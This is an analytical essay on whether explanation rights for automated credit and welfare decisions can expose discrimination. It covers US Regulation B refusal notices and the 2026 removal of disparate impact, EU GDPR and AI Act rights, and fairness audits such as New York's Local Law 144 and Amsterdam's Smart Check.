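In the United States and the European Union, a person whose bank refuses her a loan can usually demand the reasons, but none of the main rules entitles her to learn how the bank treated other people. The argument's fifth premise, that the reader can act on what an explanation reveals, therefore holds better for correcting a mistake than for proving discrimination. The premise became weaker in the United States in July 2026, when a federal regulator's decision to drop disparate impact from its credit rules took effect.

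| Rule | Who must explain | What the applicant can get | Must it show use of a protected attribute? | Must it compare groups? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | A lender that refuses credit | The specific principal reasons | Only if the attribute was a principal reason | No |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation | An organisation that makes a significant decision by automated means alone | How it used her data to reach the result | Only if it used her data on that attribute | No |
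| EU Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A lender that uses automated processing to assess a consumer | An explanation of the assessment, and a human review | Not expressly | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | An organisation that bases a significant decision on a high-risk AI system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Not expressly | No |

### The refusal notice in US credit law

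The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned credit discrimination by sex and marital status, and Congress added race, religion, age and other grounds in 1976. The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) now administers. A lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses credit, it must state its specific reasons or tell the applicant that she has a right to them.

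Under the CFPB's official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. So the law requires a lender to disclose a protected attribute that was a principal reason for a refusal. For example, if a model took points off because an applicant was a woman, and this was one of the main reasons for refusing her, the notice would have to list sex. But such a notice would be a written admission that the lender had broken the same law, so lenders are unlikely to send one.

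The notice can be much vaguer about everything else. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from America's Credit Unions, quotes a rule that a lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, or cite its internal standards. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. The CFPB commentary accepts "length of residence" in place of "too short a period of residence". By the same logic, "length of employment" is enough for the refused woman, even though it doesn't tell her whether the bank wanted more years in her present job or objected to the years she spent at home with her children.

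The notice also covers only the principal reasons. The regulation sets no number, but the commentary says that listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. Suppose a model scores her 40 points below the average approved applicant. Four inputs lower her score by 5 points each, and another 20 inputs, all weak proxies for sex, lower it by 1 point each. The commentary doesn't tell the bank to add up the proxies' effects, so the bank could list the four larger inputs and mention none of the proxies, even though the proxies account for half the shortfall.

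When a bank combines a score with a loan officer's judgement, the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed. If she narrowly passed the scoring stage and the officer then refused her, the notice has to give the officer's reasons, and it won't show that her score was low.

Outside credit, US law requires less. The Fair Credit Reporting Act applies to employers, landlords and insurers who turn someone down because of a consumer report. If they used a credit score, they must disclose it and, normally, up to four key factors that lowered it. These factors explain the score, which may come from a different company, but not how the employer or landlord used it.

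### Two circulars and their withdrawal

In 2022, the CFPB confirmed in Circular 2022-03 that lenders owe applicants specific reasons even when they use complex algorithms. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) dealt with lenders that tick boxes on the sample form. It described refusal notices as a tool to prevent and identify discrimination and set out how specific they should be.

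The second reason on the refused woman's notice was "income insufficient for amount of credit requested." The circular advised that this reason would probably not satisfy the law if an algorithm had refused someone because of her profession, even if the lender thought of the profession as a sign of future income. If the model had lowered her score because she was a nursery teacher, the bank would have had to name her profession. She might then have wondered whether such refusals fell mostly on women.

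The circular took the same view of shopping data. A lender that cut someone's credit limit because of where she shopped could not just give "purchasing history" as the reason. It would probably have to give details such as the type of shop, its location or what she bought. In 2008 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, alleged that the lender CompuCredit did something similar, limiting customers' credit because they used their cards at places such as pawn shops and nightclubs.

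The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents listed in its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The duty to give reasons survived because it comes from the Act and Regulation B. The circulars only told other enforcers how the CFPB read the law. Under a comment in the regulation's appendix, a lender still can't just tick the closest reason on the form if it isn't the one the lender used. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an article by the National Consumer Law Center, a legal advocacy organisation, lists refusal notices among the provisions that the 2026 changes left untouched.

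Even so, the withdrawal probably matters. A court could still read the regulation as the circulars did, but a lender that writes "income" when it means "profession" can now more easily argue that it complied. Better Markets (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, asked Congress to have regulators enforce the existing duty and reject the claim that a model's complexity excuses a lender from it. That request seems right, because a new duty to explain would add little if regulators don't enforce the existing one.

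### Disparate impact leaves Regulation B

From 1977, Regulation B stated that Congress had intended an "effects test" for credit, so a lender could be liable for disparate impact as well as deliberate discrimination. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, a final rule published on 22 April 2026, removed the test effective 21 July. NCLC reports that the new commentary allows neutral criteria unless they serve as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" based on a protected characteristic.

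The case for the change rests mainly on the wording of the Act. When the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under employment and housing laws, it looked for language about the consequences of actions. The CFPB finds no such language in the Act, which bans discrimination "on the basis of" sex, race and other characteristics. It also worries that fear of liability leads lenders to consider race or sex when they design their policies, or to avoid useful innovations.

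Consumer groups answered that the Supreme Court had used the words "on the basis of" when it first recognised disparate impact in employment. They also noted that the Act requires courts to consider whether a violation was intentional when they set punitive damages, which would make little sense if every violation had to be intentional. One federal appeals court has held that the Act allows disparate-impact claims, and others have assumed that it does without deciding the question. The Supreme Court has never ruled on it.

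The new rule fits poorly with the Act's history. In its 1976 report, the Senate committee expected the duty to give reasons to discourage discrimination, but it also said that courts and agencies were "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices". It did not expect refusal notices to discourage discrimination on their own. The CFPB replies that a committee report can't supply what the text of a law leaves out. Whether or not that is sound legal interpretation, it leaves the notices without the effects test that was meant to accompany them.

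The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, and most opposed the proposal. Many opponents argued that intentional discrimination is hard to prove and that the effects test was especially important for automated credit models. Better Markets argues that AI models discriminate largely through neutral-looking proxies, so the test is often the only way to detect this discrimination. The National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights organisation, has asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the rule, arguing partly that it conflicts with the Act. The organisation did not ask the court to block the rule temporarily, so the rule took effect while the case continued.

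States have their own laws, which a federal agency can't repeal. In *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, the Attorneys General of Massachusetts and 13 other states say that disparate-impact protections remain in force and that neither the President nor federal agencies can rewrite statutes. The federal Fair Housing Act also still covers mortgages and other loans secured on a home. NCLC explains that for a car loan or a credit card, borrowers may have to rely on state law, unless they can persuade a court that the CFPB has misread the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. So the refused woman's chances of challenging the bank's employment rule may depend on the kind of credit she applied for and the state she lives in.

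### What can a notice prove when intent is what counts?

Under the old test, a refusal notice was useful even if it never mentioned sex. Someone who brings a disparate-impact claim has to identify the practice that causes the disparity, and "length of employment" would have given the applicant's lawyer a practice to investigate. She would still have needed the bank's approval rates for men and women, which the notice doesn't contain.

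The same words are much less useful if she has to prove intent, because they identify a factor but not the bank's purpose in choosing it. The CFPB commentary doesn't even require the bank to explain why the factor counted against her, so a bank that adopted the rule to keep women out could send the same notice as an honest bank.

US courts have also read intent narrowly in constitutional cases. In 1979 the Supreme Court considered a Massachusetts law that gave military veterans preference for government jobs, when more than 98% of the state's veterans were men. It upheld the law because the legislature had accepted the effect on women but hadn't passed the law to bring it about. The case didn't involve credit law, so it doesn't settle how courts will read the new commentary. But if they apply the same standard, a bank could learn that its employment rule turns away far more women than men,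 keep the rule because it predicts defaults, and still comply with Regulation B.

A machine learning model can find that gaps in employment predict default without anyone at the bank having thought about women. The model has no intentions, and its developers may only have wanted accurate predictions. A proxy that the model learned from its data would then be lawful under Regulation B, but the same proxy would be unlawful if an executive had chosen it to exclude women. The harm to the applicant is the same in both cases, and she can't tell from the notice which one applies to her.

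A notice can still help prove intent if the reason it gives is false. In employment cases, US courts let juries infer discrimination from evidence that an employer gave a false reason. If the bank told the woman that her length of employment was the problem but approved men with the same gap, that would be good evidence of intent. One industry group that supported the new rule agreed that a lender remains liable if it applies a neutral policy inconsistently or adopts it for a discriminatory reason. But the woman can only discover the inconsistency by seeing other people's files.

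Group statistics also keep some value under an intent standard. The Attorneys General of Massachusetts and 13 other states argue that looking at disparate impact can "smoke out well-disguised intentional discrimination". A large unexplained gap between groups is a reason to investigate and may support other evidence, though it may not win a case alone. For both purposes, the most important evidence comes from comparing applicants, and the law does not require the notice to include that comparison.

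### What bank examiners look for

Bank supervisors, like applicants, can act on an explanation. They can demand documents that no customer will see and review thousands of decisions together. On 4 November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, gave its examiners a framework for reviewing AI, including its use in credit decisions. The OCC (2026) follows a recent executive order in calling the technology "Super Intelligence", but the term covers ordinary AI.

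The OCC's framework doesn't give anyone a right to an explanation. It sets no enforceable standards, according to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). It lists explainability among the factors a bank could consider when it rates a system's risk. It also states that a complex, opaque system can make an outcome harder to explain, but it doesn't change the bank's legal duties. A bank that can't produce accurate reasons for a refusal would therefore still break the law on notices, however its examiners judge its risk ratings.

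Better Markets criticised the framework for ignoring the risk that models will reject creditworthy people without a clear reason. Evan LeFlore, Better Markets' director of AI, asks in NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) how a bank can call its processes credible if it can't explain a refusal. The group wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models.

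US law already guarantees an explanation for refused credit, so the first demand is largely for enforcement of existing law. The second demand would add more, because an auditor can compare groups. The criticism also extends beyond this document. In August, Better Markets had complained that SR 26-2, the federal guidance on managing model risk, omitted generative AI and AI agents, leaving banks without guidance on the systems they understood least. The OCC framework mainly concerns these systems, but it lets banks decide what to do about them.

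What examiners look for in lending data probably matters more to the refused woman than anything in the framework. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, another law firm's summary, notes that the agency had already removed references to disparate impact from its guidance and deferred fair-lending examinations. Federal examiners would therefore have less reason to check whether the bank's employment rule turned away many more women than men, even if the bank's records showed that it did.

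### Reasons for automated decisions in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when an organisation makes a significant decision about them by automated means alone. For years lawyers disagreed about whether this meant a general description of the system or an account of the individual decision. Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice have considerably strengthened the right.

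The first, in December 2023, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The agency told the applicant the score and outlined its method but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision. On that view, the agency would have owed the applicant no explanation, and the bank could not have given one. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

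The second judgment, in February 2025, set out what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated the customer a poor risk. The Court ruled that the agency had to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data, in a form that an ordinary person could understand. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how much a change in the data would have changed the result. A complicated formula would not be enough, nor would a detailed description of every step of the calculation.

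That suggestion is close to a counterfactual explanation, and it allows the same cherry-picking. An agency that used someone's recorded sex would arguably have to disclose that, since the explanation has to cover how the agency used that person's data. But it would not have to point out that another input, such as a postcode, is a proxy for ethnic origin.

The Court also limited companies' use of trade secrets to withhold information. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. National law can't rule out disclosure just because a trade secret is involved. The same procedure applies when an explanation would expose other people's personal data. The procedure is sensible for checking one decision, and it may let an official see more of the model than the customer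 does, but it doesn't require anyone to calculate approval rates for men and women.

Credit applicants have a further right under Article 18(8) of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026. It covers any assessment of creditworthiness that involves automated processing of personal data, so it still applies when an employee approves the model's recommendation. The applicant can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can then give her view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision.

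The directive also bars lenders from using especially sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, religion or health, to assess creditworthiness. Sex isn't on that list, though other EU law forbids sex discrimination in services. If a lender complies, an accurate explanation of its decision should never mention ethnic origin. An explanation that doesn't mention the barred data therefore shows at most that the lender didn't use them as inputs.

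Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, extends the idea beyond credit. It covers decisions based on the "high-risk" systems listed in an annex, which include systems for hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits. If such a decision significantly affects a person in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the organisation that used the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right.

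The Act as adopted in 2024 made Article 86 applicable from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit. The proposal would not postpone Article 86 itself. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the proposal would postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so people probably could not use the right before those rules apply.

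### Can one person's explanation prove discrimination?

EU law still bans indirect discrimination, which is roughly the same as disparate impact, so a woman refused by a bank doesn't have to prove that it meant to exclude her. But she does need to compare how it treated men and women. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the bank approves 60 of the men and 42 of the women. It cites length of employment in 10 of its 40 refusal letters to men and 30 of its 58 to women. The letters that cite this reason all read the same, and each may be accurate. Someone who collected all 98 letters would see that the reason appears in 25% of the men's and 52% of the women's, but couldn't work out the approval rates without knowing how many men and women had applied.

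European courts have dealt with this problem in employment cases. In 1989 the Court of Justice considered the pay system of the Danish company Danfoss, which was so opaque that women could not tell why they earned less. It ruled that once the women had shown that women earned less than men on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer had to prove that its system did not discriminate. The employer's failure to explain its system counted against it only after the women had produced statistics about the group.

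Galina Meister, a Russian-born software engineer in Germany, had no such statistics. A company rejected her twice for a job whose requirements she appeared to meet, and it wouldn't tell her whom it had hired, if anyone. In 2012 the Court decided that EU law gave her no right to that information, but that a national court could consider the company's refusal to disclose anything when deciding whether to presume discrimination. An employer that gives an accurate but uninformative explanation is therefore in a better position than one that stays silent. A duty to explain could slightly weaken a claim like hers if the employer can meet it without revealing anything about other candidates.

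One proposal is to let people test their own counterfactuals. The applicant would choose a change to her file, and the bank would have to run the model on the altered version and give her the result. This would solve much of the cherry-picking problem, because the bank would no longer choose which change to report. The refused woman might run three tests, with results like these.

| Change she tests | Result | What it tells her |
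|---|---|---|
| "Female" becomes "male" | Refused | Her recorded sex alone did not decide the case |
| The five-year gap disappears | Approved | The gap was enough to cost her the loan |
| The reason for the gap changes from childcare to military service | Approved | The model treats two gaps of the same length differently |

The third result would give her a much stronger complaint than the words "length of employment", but no standard explanation would include it. The result comes close to showing disparate treatment, since far more women than men leave work to care for children. If the model had refused both versions, she would know that it treats all long gaps alike, and she would again need approval rates for men and women.

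The right would have practical limits. Banks would object that people could use it to copy their models, which is true for simple models. With the three-input loan score used earlier, an applicant who could see scores could work out the whole rule from four invented files. A file with no income, home or default scores 20, and changing each detail in turn reveals its weight. A bank could reduce this risk by returning only "approved" or "refused" and by limiting the number of tests. Another limit is that a bank might run the tests on a fairer model than the one it really uses, as it could in an audit.

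Most people also won't know what to test. The woman in the example tried military service because she already suspected that the bank penalised mothers. An applicant who accepts "length of employment" as a fair reason would probably test a higher income or a smaller loan, and learn something useful about getting credit but nothing about discrimination. Consumer organisations could help by suggesting tests and pooling the answers. The pooled answers would also provide some of the comparisons that single explanations lack.

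Even a successful challenge may change little for others. Under the Consumer Credit Directive, the woman can tell the bank that she spent the five years raising children and ask it to review her case. A sympathetic employee may well approve the loan. She then has little reason to go to court, and the bank can keep using the same rule for other women who apply.

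## What other tests can find unfair decisions?

The most direct way to check whether a system treats groups differently is to compare its decisions about them, which can be done without explaining the system. The letter to the woman who was refused did not include this comparison. Organisations can also use a model that people can read, testers can submit pairs of applications that differ only in sex, and an independent auditor can examine the system. Each approach misses something that another can find.

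| Approach | What it can detect | What it requires | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable model | Open use of a protected attribute, or an openly harsh rule | The whole rule, and proof that the provider uses it | Proxies look innocent |
| Outcome comparison | Gaps between groups, whatever their cause | Many decisions, and each person's group | It doesn't show why the gap exists or whether it is justified |
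| Paired test | Different treatment of files that are otherwise the same | A way to submit or run altered files | Both files contain the same proxies |
| Independent audit | Whatever the auditor's tests can detect | Access to records or to the model | The test is too narrow, or nobody enforces the duty |

### Models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argues that if an explanation matched a black box in every case, it could replace the black box. Any simpler explanation must be wrong about some cases. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong about one person in ten, and people can't tell whether the explanation they received is wrong.

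Developers usually defend black boxes as more accurate. Rudin replies that for data with meaningful columns, such as criminal records or loan files, careful work often produces a simple model that predicts about as well. Her example is a short list of rules, derived from the Broward County data, that was about as accurate as COMPAS. It predicts a new arrest within two years for

- men aged 18 to 20
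- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

The list predicts no arrest for everyone else. Because it uses sex explicitly, a judge could read one line and object that it predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record but not for a 19-year-old woman with no record.

Rudin also criticises ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS. The journalists had fitted their own model to the scores and found that race helped predict them. She points out that this doesn't show that COMPAS used race, since the real formula might depend on age in a way their model couldn't capture. If the formula had been published, the journalists could have checked whether it used race. She suggests that for certain high-stakes decisions, organisations should not be allowed to use a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well.

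A readable rule can still rely on a proxy, like the rule of the bank that looks only at postcodes.

The provider must also use the rule it publishes. An applicant can check this for her own file. Under the simple loan score used earlier, someone who earns 70 thousand, rents and has never defaulted scores 55, so if the bank refuses her, it isn't following its rule. But if the bank follows the rule for women and quietly approves men who score 45, a woman with 45 points would check her refusal and find it correct.

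Some systems are interpretable for only some of the people they judge. A hybrid model applies readable rules to the cases they cover and sends the rest to a black box. Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, show an example trained on the COMPAS records. It has three rules:

- no prior crimes and aged 30 or over: will not reoffend
- more than five prior crimes and aged 24 to 30: will reoffend
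- one to three prior crimes and aged 30 or over: will not reoffend.

A black box decides every other case. No rule covers anyone under 24, so the youngest defendants never get a decision they can read.

To measure such differences, the researchers take the share of each group that the readable rules cover and subtract the smallest share from the largest. If the rules cover 70% of white defendants and 40% of Black defendants, the gap is 0.30. They trained about 10,000 models with each of four methods, using the COMPAS records and two sets of US census data. In several cases the gap came close to 1, so nearly everyone in one group got a readable decision while nearly everyone in another had their case decided by the black box. With one method, the rules generally covered a smaller share of Black defendants than of other groups. The gaps were usually largest when the rules covered between a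 quarter and three-quarters of all cases. In that range, equally accurate models often differed in which individuals their rules covered.

To narrow the gaps, Jabbar Zare and colleagues made two of the methods reject any set of rules with a gap above 0.05 during training. The gaps shrank on new cases too, and accuracy hardly changed. However, the measure covers only who gets a readable decision, which can still be harsh or unfair.

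### Comparing outcomes

An employer selects 60 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women. The selection-rate ratio is 0.48/0.60 = 0.8, exactly at the limit of the four-fifths rule. To judge whether luck could explain the difference, an auditor can compute

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the rate for everyone together, in this case 0.54. The result is 0.12/0.070, or about 1.7, which is below the usual 5% threshold of 1.96. If the employer treated men and women alike, chance would still produce a gap at least this big about 9% of the time.

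With 400 men and 400 women and the same rates, z is about 3.4, and chance would produce such a gap less than once in a thousand. The ratio is 0.8 in both cases because it measures the size of the gap, not the strength of the evidence. At these rates, about 133 applicants of each sex would be enough to pass the threshold. In a very large sample, even a small gap passes. If an employer selects 60% of 10,000 men and 58% of 10,000 women, z is 2.9 but the ratio is 0.97. An auditor should therefore report both z and the ratio.

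The ratio can also hide a large difference in refusals. If a bank approves 99% of men and 95% of women, the ratio is 0.96, though women are five times as likely to be refused.

The comparison requires data on protected attributes, which many organisations don't hold. US credit rules generally stop lenders from asking about an applicant's race except for home loans. An auditor can guess people's groups from names or addresses, but wrong guesses make the gap look smaller. If she guesses sex correctly 90% of the time in the example above, she will see rates of about 59% and 49%, and the ratio will rise from 0.80 to 0.84.

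Differing base rates pose a harder problem, one that more data won't solve. Suppose 60% of the men who apply for a loan would repay it and 48% of the women would. A bank with perfect foresight would approve exactly those people, so the ratio of women's to men's approval rates would be 0.8. The gap would come from differences in who can repay, which may reflect lower pay or time spent raising children.

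One test is to check whether a bank approves men and women equally often among people who would have repaid a loan. But the bank doesn't find out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it may have to lend to some of them as an experiment or estimate the answer from other lenders' records.

### Paired tests

In a paired test, two applications match in everything except the attribute under study. Civil rights groups have long sent Black and white testers with similar finances to ask about the same flat. Researchers do something similar on paper. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, with names assigned at random. Without asking employers to explain their decisions, they found that résumés with typically white names got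 a callback about 9.7% of the time and those with typically Black names about 6.5%, a ratio of 0.67.

Matching the files makes the test more sensitive. If testers submit 400 pairs to a lender, the results might look like this:

| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both approved | 180 |
| Both refused | 180 |
| Only the man approved | 28 |
| Only the woman approved | 12 |

The lender approved 52% of the men and 48% of the women. If these were unrelated applicants, z would be only 1.1. McNemar's test, which Arcuschin and colleagues used on language models, counts only the 40 pairs with different answers and gives a z of about 2.5, which passes the threshold.

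Someone who can run the model may need only one pair, unless its answers vary from run to run, as language models' answers do.

A paired test doesn't reveal the unequal burden of a rule that favors unbroken employment, because both files contain the same employment gap. Testers can vary the gap to see how much it affects the decision, but they need figures for men and women to work out which group the rule burdens more.

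Names are also imperfect signals, since they can suggest class or age as well as race. Outsiders can test job advertisements much more easily than loans, because lenders check identity and credit history, and lying on a loan application can be a crime. The bank or its supervisor can more easily run paired tests for credit.

### New York City's audit law

An independent auditor with enough access can use any of these tests. New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires employers to commission an audit before they use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion. The law prescribes an outcome comparison, and Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) describe the rules in *Auditing the Audits*. The auditor must report selection rates and their ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool gives scores, she reports the share of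 each group that scores above the median. The audit must be no more than a year old, and the employer must publish a summary on its website.

The law doesn't set a minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it might be breaking others. The law also leaves out age and disability.

New York City's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that employers must tell candidates about the tool and how to request an alternative. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

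Few employers have published an audit. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching and found 116 audits, in 44 reports, published by early November 2024. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, and outsiders can't easily check, so a missing audit doesn't show that a company broke the law.

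Of the 116 audits, 53% included at least one ratio below 0.8, but a single audit can contain dozens of ratios, some for very small groups, so a few low ones may be due to chance. An earlier study that Gerchick and colleagues cite found that 96% of 386 ratios from 13 reports were above 0.8. The low ratios in the 116 audits all came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex combined, and none from comparing men with women overall.

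The bigger problem is that the published ratios may not reflect how an employer uses its tool. Auditors may pool data from several employers, so an employer can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own decisions. If there isn't enough real data, auditors may use test data, and in at least one case the applicants' scores came from a random number generator.

The median can also mislead. In a pool of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, half of each group might score above it, which gives a ratio of 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the 200 highest scorers, and 140 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 60/140, or 0.43, and the audit wouldn't have to include it.

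Most audits (83%) lacked the race or sex of some applicants. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest selection rates that each group could have:

selected / (applicants + x) ≤ true rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applicants + x)

Here x is the number of people whose group is unknown. In the earlier example, 48 of 100 women got through. If another 50 applicants didn't give their sex, and all of them were women, the true rate for women could be between 32% and 65%. With the men's rate still at 60%, the ratio could be between 0.53 and 1.09. By this method, 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the method's assumption is extreme. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure was 28%.

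Employers also have a reason to withhold bad results. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a study that found audits for only about one employer in twenty, most of them favourable. The researchers reasoned that a company's lawyers may consider it safer to ignore the law than to publish evidence that could support a discrimination suit. If the researchers are right, the published audits make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

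Enforcement has done little to change that calculation. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints, but when state auditors called the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department. According to DLA Piper, the New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the department had found one problem in its review of 32 companies' published audits, while state auditors found at least 17 in the same material. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

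Enforcement may now be getting stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), another law firm's advice to clients, reports that the department has a larger budget, more staff and a new research division, and that its commissioner has taken an early interest in algorithmic decisions. More inspections would help with missing audits, but they wouldn't make the median a better test.

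### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam did much more than New York's law requires. In 2019 the city began designing a model called Smart Check to decide which welfare applications to investigate. An investigation can involve bank statements, interviews and home visits, and more than half found nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find real problems in a higher share of cases. It also wanted to avoid another scandal like the one that led the Dutch government to resign in 2021. Officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, many of them migrants or children of migrants, of child benefit fraud.

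The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff can see what raised a score. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the model used 15 inputs, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Smart Check did well on openness and unawareness, the first two approaches to fairness that people usually try.

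The city then tested it on applications from 2021 and 2022. Human experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by the investigative journalism group Lighthouse Reports, gives these results for the first model.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
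| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last. Going by these figures, the experts judged that 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the non-Dutch ones needed investigating. When base rates differ, a model generally can't equalise all these measures at once. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch applicants, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women.

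To correct this, the developers reweighted the training data. Among past cases that had needed investigating, they gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to people with Western ones, and they did the reverse among the other cases. After they retrained the model, the gap by nationality almost disappeared. In *Researchworthiness*, its entry on the Algorithm Register, a public register of government algorithms, the city stated that the model treated groups more equally than the city's existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

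In mid-2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. An employee still checked each flagged application before anyone investigated it. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and it was hardly better at finding applications that needed investigating. The bias also returned in the opposite direction, with Dutch applicants now more likely than non-Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, and women 22% more likely than men. In November 2023 the city official in charge, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consulting firm.

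Comparing outcomes revealed the bias both times. Nobody found it by reading the model, although the model was designed to be readable. Its 15 inputs looked reasonable, and seeing how each one affected a score didn't show how often the model wrongly flagged people from each group. To measure that, the city needed data on applicants' nationality and sex, and it needed experts to establish which flags were wrong. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its own welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and the French social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

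But the comparison could reveal gaps only between groups that someone thought to compare. The journalists found that the model was also more likely to wrongly flag parents, a group the city hadn't checked, and that reweighting had made this worse.

Chance may also explain part of the reversal. If the pilot had covered 800 women and 800 men and wrongly flagged 16.5% of the women and 13.5% of the men, women would have been 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged, but z would be only 1.7. With rates of 33% and 27%, the relative gap would be the same, but z would be 2.6. The higher rates are possible because the pilot model flagged too many people. A longer pilot would have given a firmer answer in either case, and the project's manager wanted another 12 months.

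Dropping the model didn't make the process fair, because Amsterdam went back to relying on caseworkers, and the city's own test had found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Few organisations test their caseworkers this way. A council of welfare recipients and their advocates had opposed Smart Check from the start, partly because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. They thought this made scoring everyone disproportionate, an objection that comparing error rates could not have settled.

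The case also shows how outsiders can test a system without seeing personal data. EU privacy law stopped the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists wrote the tests, city staff ran them, and the city returned the totals. Lighthouse Reports says in *The Limits of Ethical AI* that it knows of no earlier case of this. The method requires trusting the city, which could have altered the totals, though they largely matched its internal reports.

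### What explanations add

Once someone has measured a gap, an explanation can help to find its cause. For the employer that selects 60% of men and 48% of women, feature attributions might suggest that most of the gap comes from a rule about unbroken employment. The auditor can check by running the model without the rule. If it now selects 60% of men and 57% of women, the ratio of women's to men's selection rates rises from 0.80 to 0.95, and she has found the main cause. If the ratio barely changes, the attribution was misleading or other inputs carry the same information.

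Where disparate impact is still unlawful, evidence that a model works just as well without the employment rule could defeat the employer's business defence in court.

Smart Check was well suited to this kind of analysis because the model adds up a contribution from each input. The city could have taken everyone who didn't need investigating and compared each input's average contribution for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. That might have shown whether an input such as earlier benefits or the number of addresses produced most of the wrong flags. Reweighting can narrow a gap without showing which input caused it.

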